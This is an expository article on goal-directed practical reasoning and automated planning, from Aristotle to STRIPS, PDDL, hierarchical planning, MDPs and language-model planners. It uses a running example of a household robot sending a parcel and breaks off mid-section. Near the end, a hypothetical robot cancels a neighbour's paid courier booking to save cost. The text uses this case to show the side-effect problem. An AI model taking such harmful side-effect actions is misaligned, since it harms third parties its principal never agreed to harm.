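# Goal-directed practical reasoning in artificial agents and in joint human-machine action

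## What practical reasoning is and what an agent needs for it

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. It ends in a decision or an action, whereas theoretical reasoning ends in a belief. For example, working out whether to go to a shop is practical reasoning, while working out whether it is still open is theoretical. Philosophers have studied practical reasoning since Aristotle. An agent is anything that acts on the world in pursuit of goals, and since the late 1960s artificial intelligence researchers have built agents that do some practical reasoning. These programs take a goal, look for actions that would achieve it, and often carry them out. The problem is harder when the program works with a person who has her own plans.

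A small example shows most of the difficulties. Ana has a household robot and a parcel that must reach a depot before it closes at 17:00. Packing the parcel takes 20 minutes, printing the label takes 5, and carrying the parcel to the depot takes 15. Ana can also pay a courier 8 euros to carry it, if she books by 15:00. One agent working alone needs 20 + 5 + 15 = 40 minutes and must start by 16:20. If one packs while the other prints the label, they need 20 + 15 = 35 minutes and can start as late as 16:25. Working together saves only five minutes because neither can carry the parcel until it is packed and labelled.

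### Beliefs, intentions and what the reasoning ends in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* distinguishes theoretical reasoning, which modifies beliefs, from practical reasoning, which modifies intentions. The two respond to the facts in opposite ways. Suppose Ana sees a parcel on the kitchen table. If she believed it was at the depot, she should drop that belief. If she intended it to be at the depot, seeing it on the table gives her no reason to drop the intention, and she should pick it up and take it there.

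Practical reasoning still depends on theoretical reasoning throughout. Ana cannot decide sensibly without knowing whether 25 minutes are enough for the walk, which is a question of fact. Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, argued that a machine cannot gather its facts first and plan afterwards, because planning determines which facts are worth finding out. Ana, for example, has no reason to check the courier's booking hours until the courier has come up as an option.

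Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On the narrowest view it ends in a judgement about what one ought to do, on a broader view in an intention, and on the broadest in the action itself. The dispute has a counterpart in engineering, where a program may produce the judgement "the parcel should go by courier" without booking the courier.

### Ends, means and the practical syllogism

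Choosing an end is a different task from finding means to it. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, calls choosing a state of affairs to bring about "deliberation" and searching for a way to bring it about "means-ends reasoning". Aristotle used "deliberation" for the second task in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." Many scholars doubt that he meant to exclude all reasoning about ends. In his example, a doctor takes healing for granted as the end and works backwards, asking what would produce it and what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do himself. He then starts acting with the last step he found. If he meets an impossibility during the search, such as needing money he cannot get, he gives up. For the parcel, the chain runs back from the depot to the walk, then to a packed and labelled box, and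 then to an empty box and a roll of tape.

Aristotle also supplied the first model of how such reasoning concludes. In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, his treatise on how animals move, a man reasons that he needs a covering and that a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat; he ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. The premises concern the good (here the need for a covering) and the possible, and the conclusion is an action. Later writers named this pattern the practical syllogism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), Aristotle did not use the expression, and he offered the comparison with reasoning to explain what sets an animal in motion, namely a desire together with the perception of something that would satisfy it. The later tradition turned it into a model of deliberation, which is the reading that matters for machines.

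In Ana's case, the premises are that the parcel must be at the depot by 17:00 and that carrying it there would achieve this, so she carries it. The pattern does not determine which of several sufficient means to choose, because at 14:30 a syllogism that uses the courier instead of the walk is just as good.

Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, use a logic of actions to make these distinctions exact. In their logic, [a]E means that E holds after every possible outcome of doing a, and ⟨a⟩E means that E holds after at least one possible outcome. An action a is a weakly sufficient means to the end E when ⟨a⟩E is true, so that doing a may bring E about. It is strongly sufficient when [a]E is true and the agent can actually do a, which they write as [a]E ∧ ⟨a⟩⊤, where ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true. Without the second condition, an impossible action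 would count as strongly sufficient for every end. For example, at 15:30 nobody can book the courier any more, so booking has no possible outcomes, and "every outcome of booking gets the parcel to the depot" is true only because there are no outcomes.

A means is necessary if every possible way of reaching an attainable end involves it. In a standard example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a man wants to make a hut habitable, it will not become habitable unless he heats it, and therefore he must heat it. An agent must take a means she knows is necessary or give up the end, but she can decline one that is merely sufficient. If Ana wants the parcel delivered and knows that it cannot go unpacked, she has to see to the packing or give up on the delivery. The courier is only a sufficient means, so she can refuse it without being irrational, since she may prefer to keep her 8 euros.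 An agent therefore needs some further way of choosing among the means that would work.

### The basic vocabulary

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues. These three notions are central, but a few related terms also need defining because authors use them in different ways.

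| Term | Meaning | With the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Information the agent holds about the world, itself or others; it can be wrong | The depot closes at 17:00 |
| Desire | A state of affairs the agent would like; desires can conflict | To avoid the walk; to save 8 euros |
| Goal | A state of affairs the agent is to bring about | The parcel is at the depot by 17:00 |
| Recipe | A known way of doing something, which the agent may or may not have decided to use | Pack, label, carry |
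| Plan | A set of steps towards a goal; an adopted plan is one the agent has decided to carry out | Pack at 15:30, print at 15:50, leave at 15:55 |
| Intention | A goal or action the agent has settled on and will keep to unless it finds reason to reconsider | To walk and leave the courier alone |

Much of the literature treats "desire" and "goal" as the same, as de Silva and colleagues do. The distinction between a recipe and an adopted plan matters more. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack kept the two in separate parts of their design and used "plan" only for what the agent has adopted. A robot may have a dozen recipes for sending parcels without intending to send one. Desires differ from intentions in a similar way. Ana can want both to avoid the walk and to save 8 euros, but she cannot sensibly intend both if the parcel is to go today.

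In a program, words like "belief" name data structures. A robot's "belief" that the depot closes at 17:00 is an entry in memory that its other routines read. Calling it a belief leaves open whether the robot has a mind in any richer sense.

### Why an agent cannot compute the best action at every moment

An agent can choose among means by scoring every available course of action and taking the one with the highest score. To score an action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Decision theorists call this total the action's expected utility. An agent that could repeat this calculation at every instant would apparently need no plans or intentions.

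Bratman and colleagues gave the standard reason why no real agent can work this way. Computation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind it. The number of options is also a problem, since ten errands can be done in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose that Ana's robot starts comparing the walk with the courier at 14:50 and finishes at 15:05. Even if it correctly concludes that the courier was the better choice at 14:50, that option is gone, and by continuing to think the robot has in effect chosen the walk.

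Practical reasoning is also difficult because an agent's knowledge is limited. Pollock observed that plans sometimes fail because the agent believes something false, but much more often because it does not know enough. In his example, opening a can, filling a bowl and putting it in front of a cat is usually enough to feed it, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or has been frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. An agent that waited for a plan that was guaranteed to work would never feed the cat. People look for plans that are likely to succeed, and they often settle for one that is good enough. According to Michael Bratman's theory of intention, settling on a plan also saves an agent from constantly reconsidering every question.

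Even with faster computers and better models, the world can still change while an agent is deliberating. Developers train language-model agents on coding, mathematics and computer use, all tasks in which, as *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out, the world waits for the agent to act. Some games don't wait. In the tests of *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the model's last command stays in effect until the next one arrives, and Mario runs into an enemy before the command to jump comes. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) notes that the right amount of thought also varies within a single task. A Tetris player can compare placements while the piece is high above the stack, but has to stop comparing and choose as it comes down.

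Combining fast and slow reasoning seems to help. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compared agents that answer quickly on a small computation budget with agents that reason at length. A system that used both kinds of reasoning outperformed either alone as the tasks grew harder and the time shorter. The tasks were games, which change much faster than a household does. An agent's thinking time matters relative to how fast its options disappear, so a robot that reasons for half a minute does Ana no harm at 14:00, but that is a long delay at 14:59.

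### Three kinds of machine

Engineers have built agents for such tasks in three main ways.

- A planner is a program that searches for a plan, given a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal.
- A BDI architecture (for belief, desire and intention) is an agent design with separate stores for beliefs, desires or goals, and intentions, and with a cycle that updates them and carries out the next step of an adopted plan.
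- A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, choosing its next step from the results so far; van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that runs the loop.

The vocabulary of belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs also applies to language-model agents, though less neatly. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) identifies a language-model agent's intentions with its active plans and queued tool calls. An engineer can read the stored intentions of a BDI program, but an intention in a language-model agent may be no more than a line in a long text, which the model may or may not act on ten steps later.

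### Acting together and acting side by side

So far, Ana and the robot could be two agents who happen to share a kitchen. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) uses driving to illustrate what is missing. Motorists in ordinary traffic act in parallel, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy are doing something together, which makes it joint action.

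*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy requires more than two drivers who each intend to do their part and know this of each other. In its example, driver A leads B until B knows the way home. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, his own goal has become impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The arrangement can fail even when both drivers mean well. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B, foreseeing this, may be afraid to pull over at all. In a working convoy, the drivers signal when they start and keep each other in sight, and B tells A when he knows the way.

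The same holds in the kitchen. Ana starts packing at 16:25 while the robot prints the label, and the printer jams. If the two are merely working in parallel, the robot may abandon the label without telling her. Ana then finishes the box at 16:45, finds no label, and reaches the depot at 17:05 even if she clears the jam at once and prints one in five minutes. Had the robot reported the jam immediately, it could have taken over the packing while she dealt with the printer. Philosophers and computer scientists give different accounts of the shared intention that would make the robot's report part of the job, but on all of these accounts the 35-minute parallel schedule is safe only if nothing goes wrong.

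### The steps of the task

The builders of Ana's robot have to solve a series of problems, first for the robot alone and then for Ana and the robot together. The solution to one problem can fail even when the others work, so evaluators have to examine each separately.

1. Describing the task and finding a plan: which actions exist, how long they take, and what order gets the parcel there by 17:00.
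2. Ruling out means that Ana would not accept, such as spending her 8 euros without asking.
3. Committing to a plan, and doing so before 15:00 if the courier is to remain a real option.
4. Carrying out the plan and deciding when to reconsider it, for instance after a printer jam.
5. Working out what Ana is trying to do when she reaches for the tape without a word.
6. Deciding whether the robot can share an intention with her or can only support hers.
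7. Making a joint plan and dividing the work between them.
8. Keeping each other informed while they act.
9. Deciding who decides, say at 14:55, when the courier looks necessary and Ana is not answering.
10. Testing whether Ana and the robot work well together, which good results from each of them alone do not establish.

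## Describing the task and finding a plan

Means-ends reasoning becomes a search problem once somebody has written down what is true at the start, what each action changes, and what should be true at the end. A planner can then try out sequences of actions on this description, where mistakes do no harm. Most of these descriptions follow STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971.

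### The parcel as states and actions

In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action has a cost and three sets of facts: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If the state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, carrying out a leads to the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The planner takes out the deleted facts, puts in the added ones and leaves everything else alone. The goal is a set of facts too. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing the whole goal. Ana's task looks like this:

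| Action | Minutes | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack | 20 | Parcel at home; tape in the house | Packed | Tape in the house |
| Print label | 5 | Parcel at home | Labelled | Nothing |
| Carry | 15 | Parcel at home; packed; labelled | Parcel at depot | Parcel at home |

Packing deletes the fact that there is tape because, in this version of the example, one parcel uses up the roll. At the start, the parcel is at home and there is tape in the house. A planner can reach only five states (the starting state, packed only, labelled only, packed and labelled, and delivered), and two plans lead to the goal without a wasted step. They differ in whether packing or printing comes first, and each takes 40 minutes.

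This description does not represent time. Action costs are added together, so plain STRIPS cannot express the 17:00 deadline or the 35-minute schedule in which one agent packs while the other prints. Later extensions added numbers and durations to handle such cases.

The usual notation today is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998 and made it possible to run different planners on the same problems in an International Planning Competition. PDDL splits a description into two files. The domain file holds what is true of parcels in general, including action schemas with blanks in them:

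```
(:action pack
  :parameters (?p - parcel)
  :precondition (and (at-home ?p) (have-tape))
  :effect (and (packed ?p) (not (have-tape))))
```

The task file lists the actual parcels, the starting facts and the goal. Ana's robot could therefore reuse one domain file and write a new task file for each errand. Before it searches, a planner usually fills in the blanks in the domain file's actions with every suitable object, a step called grounding.

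### Working backwards, and where it goes wrong

The idea of searching from the goal is older than STRIPS. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operator (an action) that would remove it. If the operator's preconditions were not yet true, making them true became a new subgoal, and the program repeated the process for that subgoal. In the parcel example, this method works backward from the depot to the walk to the packing, just as Aristotle's doctor reasons backward from his goal.

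Backward search, or regression, makes the procedure exact. The planner starts with the goal as its set of facts to achieve. At each step, it chooses an action that adds at least one of these facts and deletes none of them, then removes the facts the action adds from the set and inserts the action's preconditions. From {parcel at depot}, carrying leads back to {parcel at home, packed, labelled}. Packing then leads back to {parcel at home, labelled, tape in the house}, and printing to {parcel at home, tape in the house}. Those facts are true at the start, so the search ends, and the plan is the chosen actions in reverse order.

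The General Problem Solver worked on one difference at a time, whereas regression keeps track of the whole set. A problem with three blocks shows why this matters. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a planner achieves "A on B" first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it achieves "B on C" first, it buries A under two blocks. Whichever subgoal it finishes first, it has to undo that subgoal to reach the other. The best plan interleaves the two subgoals and takes three moves, putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner that starts with "A on B" and then has to undo and redo it needs five moves.

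This is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in his 1973 thesis. It proves by counterexample that a planner cannot always solve subgoals separately and then combine the solutions in sequence.

### The difficulty of search, and how an estimate helps

Even a short task description can have a huge number of states. Each of Ana's parcels can be in five conditions, so with twenty parcels and plenty of tape there are 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The shortest plan can also be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. These are worst cases, and many families of tasks are much easier. For example, any solvable block-stacking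 task can be solved by the crude method of putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch.

Planners handle large state spaces by estimating how far each state is from the goal and looking first at the states that seem close. This estimate is called a heuristic. One of the most successful ways to get one is to solve an easier problem in which actions never delete anything. Suppose Ana has one roll of tape and two parcels that take 20 minutes each to pack. Each parcel uses up a whole roll, and going out for another takes 10 minutes. If packing does not delete the tape, the same roll serves for both parcels and the estimate is 40 minutes. The real task takes 50 minutes because somebody has to fetch a second roll.

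The estimate is too low, which turns out to be useful. Every real plan still works when actions delete nothing, so the cheapest plan for the easier problem can never cost more than the cheapest real one. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible. The A* search algorithm, from 1968, always expands the state with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far to s and h(s) is the estimated cost from there to the goal. If h is admissible, the first plan A* returns is optimal, meaning that no plan is cheaper. Unfortunately, finding the exact cheapest plan without deletions is itself NP-hard. Fast Forward, a planner from 2000, settles for any reasonable plan to the easier problem, which it can find quickly. Its estimates can therefore be too high, and it gives up the guarantee of an optimal plan. Planners that accept any valid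 plan are called satisficing.

Planners now solve far more tasks than they did in the late 1990s. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) got 29 satisficing planners from past competitions running on modern computers and gave each 30 minutes per task in 42 domains. BlackBox2, the best of the 1998 planners, solved 42 tasks. Fast Forward solved 537, the 2011 version of LAMA (which also uses facts that must be true at some point in every plan) solved 781, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. All ran on the same hardware, so the gains come from better algorithms. But newer planners are not better in every domain. On Scanalyzer, where almost no planner solves more than 20 tasks, System R, from 2000, solves all 30.

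### Planning with recipes

A STRIPS planner has to discover that sending a parcel involves packing, labelling and carrying, but Ana already knows this and can write it down in a hierarchical task network (HTN). The planner starts from a compound task such as "send the parcel" and replaces it with subtasks according to a method, which is a recipe in the sense used here. One method is to pack, label and carry the parcel. Another is to book the courier, pack and label the parcel, and hand it over. The planner keeps decomposing tasks until only actions the robot can carry out directly are left, and it backtracks to another method if one fails.

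This usually shortens the search and produces plans that look familiar to the people who have to work with them, but it requires more modelling. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* that experts have to define the tasks, methods and ordering rules, and that the resulting models are harder to check and maintain than flat ones. An HTN planner can also produce only the plans its methods allow. If a neighbour is about to drive past the depot, a STRIPS planner that has "give the parcel to the neighbour" among its actions can use that action in a plan, but an HTN planner can do so only if one of its methods includes it.

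HTNs are also more expressive than STRIPS, but this makes planning harder. Erol, Hendler and Nau showed in 1994 that no algorithm can decide for every HTN task whether it has a solution. Restrictions can make the problem decidable. Lauer, Zhang, Haslum and Bercher (ICAPS 2026) show that unordered HTN planning is in PSPACE and can still model problems that STRIPS cannot.

### Planning with uncertain outcomes

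So far every action has had one outcome. A Markov decision process (MDP) instead gives each action a probability P(s′ | s, a) of leading from state s to each possible next state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative for costs. These may depend on the current state but not on how the agent got there. The solution is a policy, which names an action for every state. The best achievable value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation:

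V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A state's value is the immediate reward from the best action plus the average value of the states that action may lead to, discounted by γ.

Suppose the parcel is packed but has no label, and it must leave the house by 16:45. Delivery today is worth 30 euros to Ana. Her printer takes 5 minutes per attempt and works 70% of the time. The copy shop next door takes 10 minutes, always succeeds and charges 2 euros. With a deadline this close γ can be 1, and the calculation runs backwards from the deadline:

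- At 16:40 there is time for one attempt at home, worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 euros. The copy shop would take too long.
- At 16:35 the copy shop is worth 30 − 2 = 28. Printing at home is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 21 = 27.3, so the copy shop is better.
- At 16:30 the copy shop is still worth 28, but printing at home is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 28 = 29.4, because the shop remains available if the printer fails.

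The best policy is to try the printer at 16:30 and, if it fails, go next door at 16:35. A classical planner cannot represent this reasoning because it would have to treat the printer as either working or broken.

Somebody has to supply an MDP's probabilities, and its states multiply as fast as those of STRIPS. If Ana's printer almost always works, a classical plan is good enough, and the robot can replan after the rare jam. HTNs are better when good recipes exist and people want the robot to stick to them. An MDP is worth the extra work when failures are common and some early choices, such as letting the courier's booking deadline pass, cannot be undone.

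### Language models as planners

All of these methods need a formal description. A language model can instead write a plan directly from the task in Ana's own words, but for several years such plans were bad. PlanBench, a test set that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, gave models small planning tasks and checked the answers mechanically. Its block-stacking tasks had at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed the check, especially when the testers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. Follow-up studies found that models made their plans worse by criticising them, while an external program that checked the plans made them better. Many researchers concluded that language models cannot plan on their own.

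That conclusion is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include block stacking, lifts, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The largest block-stacking task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. The validator VAL checked every plan. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

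| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar won tracks of the 2023 competition, so the models are being compared with strong planners. The totals don't show how much the results varied between domains. In Spanner, where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles on a planet, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

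Remembering these domains from training data may explain part of the models' performance, but it cannot explain most of it. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, even with scrambled names. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across them when the names were scrambled.

Language models need far more computation than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. Classical planners also produce plans that are valid for the description by construction, and many will eventually find a plan if one exists. Language models guarantee neither, which is why Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check their plans. The lack of guarantees is manageable for a household robot, because checking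 a plan takes far less computation than finding one.

Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether plans were valid and left optimal planning as an open question, noting that classical planners still had a decisive advantage in it. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could plan optimally on specially built block-stacking tasks. They report that the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision" on tasks too large for LAMA. But in their experiment that increased the number of goal blocks, about 58% of the model's plans were valid, and it solved only 21% of the tasks optimally.

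The tasks also made planning easier for the model, because each tower held at most one block that the goal mentioned. The subgoals therefore did not interfere with each other as they do in the Sussman anomaly, and an optimal plan needed two actions for every block in the way and two for each block stacked on the new tower. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the share of optimal solutions fell to 10%, and the valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than optimal. A* solved none of these tasks, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

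### Two separable abilities

Planning may involve more than one skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning tasks. They then compared statistical models of the answers, borrowed from educational testing. The best compromise between fit and simplicity had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with the probability of a correct answer being

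p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the two factors multiply, a high score on one ability cannot make up for a low score on the other.

The first ability covers single steps: whether an action is applicable now and what it changes, as in "Can the robot carry the parcel now?" The second concerns what is reachable, as in "Can both parcels ever be packed if there is one roll of tape and nowhere to buy more?" Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. When Huang and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of reachable states, its accuracy on one kind of reachability question rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem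 or enumerated its states wrongly. Huang and colleagues did not test larger proprietary models, which may not have this weakness.

Difference reduction can help with the first ability. In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, Li and Kingsford (2026) turned the General Problem Solver's procedure into a prompt for 189 liquid-mixing problems. A planner cannot list every possible action in these problems, because the amount to pour can be any number. Li and Kingsford instructed the model to find a gap between state and goal, propose an action that closes it, derive any missing amount, and write out the complete new state after each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.5%, up from 77.8% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. GPT-5.4 gained less, and did no better than with a rival prompt. The models' built-in reasoning mode was switched off, so the gains may be smaller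 in normal use. In one failed attempt with a different prompt, a model emptied a vessel and later poured from it again, which is the two-parcel mistake of keeping a fact that is no longer true.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that when a language-model agent picks one step at a time, scoring each on its own merits, it makes early commitments that it cannot take back, and the result can be arbitrarily far from the best plan. Searching over more candidates does not fix this if the scores still ignore later consequences, but looking even one step ahead avoids some of these mistakes. At 14:58, for instance, packing looks like progress and booking the courier looks like a waste of 8 euros, so an agent has a reason to book first only if it considers what happens after 15:00.

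### Language models that write for planners

Engineers can ask a model for the PDDL description and leave the search to a planner, instead of asking the model for a plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns the request into PDDL, a planner tries to solve it, and further model calls use the error messages to repair the description. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49% when answering directly and between 90% and 100% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% either way.

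The low direct scores for GPT-5.4 are odd, given that Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved much harder tasks written in PDDL. Part of the gain may therefore come from the set-up. The grading was also inconsistent. When the language model that judged the answers did so three times, the success rate on one task set varied by as much as 12 percentage points. The planner barely helped the stronger models on scheduling problems, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on hard Sokoban tasks from 78% to 20%.

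Having a language model describe the task and a separate planner solve it makes most sense when the model plans badly on its own. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to write PDDL for the planner Fast Downward. Models that planned directly could perform about as well in some domains, but their performance dropped sharply on block stacking. Hierarchical descriptions are harder to write than flat ones. When Puerta-Merino and colleagues had a model describe 2,270 PlanBench tasks, 20% of the flat descriptions were syntactically valid, compared with 1% of the hierarchical ones.

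A third option is to have the model write part of the planner, such as a heuristic. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue for this because people can verify a program once and then run it on many tasks with little computation, without calling the model again. An online *leaderboard* of heuristics written by language models lists GPT-5's as solving 450 of 720 competition tasks when a simple planner uses them. Such heuristics aren't guaranteed to be admissible, so the plans may be suboptimal.

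Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, supply the missing guarantee. In their system a language model writes a heuristic for a domain together with a proof that it never overestimates, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the proof. Two conditions are enough. The heuristic must be zero at every goal state, and for every action a leading from s to s′ it must satisfy

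h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′),

where c(a) is the cost of the action. The estimate then falls by at most the cost of each action along any plan. Since it ends at zero, it cannot have started above the plan's total cost.

For a lift with W passengers waiting and R aboard, the model's heuristic is 2W + R + F, where F is the number of other floors the lift must visit. Each waiting passenger has to get in and out, while each passenger aboard only has to get out. No action can reduce the total by more than one, so the second condition holds when every action costs one.

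With heuristics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks optimally, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the strongest conventional optimal planner. On three new domains that the model could not have seen in training, it solved 67 of 270 tasks, compared with 51 for Scorpion. This largely answers the question that Corrêa and colleagues left open, though with a different method from the one they tested. In LeanPlan, the model writes the heuristic and A* finds the plan. However, LeanPlan counts every action equally, so for Ana it would minimise the number of steps and ignore that packing takes four times as long as printing.

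### How failure shows

A plan can fail in two ways, but only invalidity is easy to detect. A plan is invalid if an action's preconditions are not true when its turn comes, or if the goal is not true at the end. A validator finds these errors by working through the plan step by step. If a language model proposes to pack both of Ana's parcels with one roll of tape, the check fails at the second parcel.

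In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to 50 tasks that they described to the models in words, without showing them the PDDL. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a complete plan in advance. When agents acted step by step and one inapplicable action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%, even though an agent could have planned everything before acting. The models were older than those Corrêa and colleagues used, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

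More worryingly, when given the ten tasks that had no solution, the models recognised this in under 10% of attempts. For example, at 16:30 on a day without a courier, no plan gets an unpacked parcel to the depot by 17:00. A planner that searches every possibility can establish and report this, but a model that nearly always produces a plan would have Ana pack the parcel even though it can't arrive in time.

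The second kind of failure is a valid plan for a wrongly described task. Suppose the description omits the requirement that a parcel have a label before it is carried. The planner returns "pack, carry", which takes only 35 minutes. The validator accepts this plan because it uses the same description, but the depot rejects the parcel.

If the description requires too much or omits an effect, for instance because packing does not add "packed", the planner finds no plan and somebody looks for the mistake. Other errors, such as a missing precondition or a missing deletion, make the task look easier than it is, so the planner still returns a plan and the error can go unnoticed. Puerta-Merino and colleagues give examples of both. In one, a model left an effect out of the action for stacking a block, and the planner found no plan. In another, the model left a step out of a recipe for moving a block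 to the table, and the planner found a plan that was probably incomplete.

Language models make the second kind of failure more likely because they almost always produce a description when asked. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), models wrote formal goals even when the domain could not express or achieve what the person had asked for. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) attributes mismatches between request and description to the ambiguity of ordinary language and to the models' limited ability to check their own work. People make such mistakes too. LeanPlan's checks found an official competition task that listed a floor tile as clear while a robot was standing on it, which allowed a second robot to drive onto the same tile.

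A validator can still help if its results are checked against knowledge from outside the description. Ana knows that "pack, print, carry" succeeds and that "pack, carry" does not. If the validator rejects the first or accepts the second, the description is wrong. It also helps to translate the finished plan back into plain language, as the system of La Malfa and colleagues does, because Ana is much more likely to notice a missing label in a list of three steps than in a PDDL file.

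## Ruling out means the person would not accept

A plan can be valid, cheap and on time even though Ana would never have agreed to it. Suppose nobody can walk to the depot this afternoon, so the parcel has to go by courier. The robot can book a slot for 8 euros, or it can cancel a neighbour's paid booking and use that slot for Ana's parcel, which costs Ana nothing. Either way the parcel arrives by 17:00, so a planner that minimises cost will cancel the neighbour's booking.

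The task description may even record the harm. In STRIPS, cancelling deletes the fact that the neighbour has a slot. But a deleted fact affects the planner's search only if a later action requires it or the goal includes it, and Ana's goal is only that the parcel be at the depot. The robot would intend the cancellation and merely foresee that the neighbour's parcel will be stranded, but that distinction makes no difference to the search. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, makes the general point that an objective covering only part of the world implies indifference to the rest. Kant made a similar point about human reasoning in 1785. He wrote that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions, because each set serves its purpose.

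The limit therefore has to come from somewhere else. Engineers can forbid certain means, penalize side effects, or make the agent uncertain enough about what Ana wants that it asks her.

### Prohibitions and norms

The simplest prohibition is an extra precondition. Here the robot can cancel a booking only if it is Ana's:

```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?b - booking)
  :precondition (booked-by ?b ana)
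  :effect (not (active ?b)))
```

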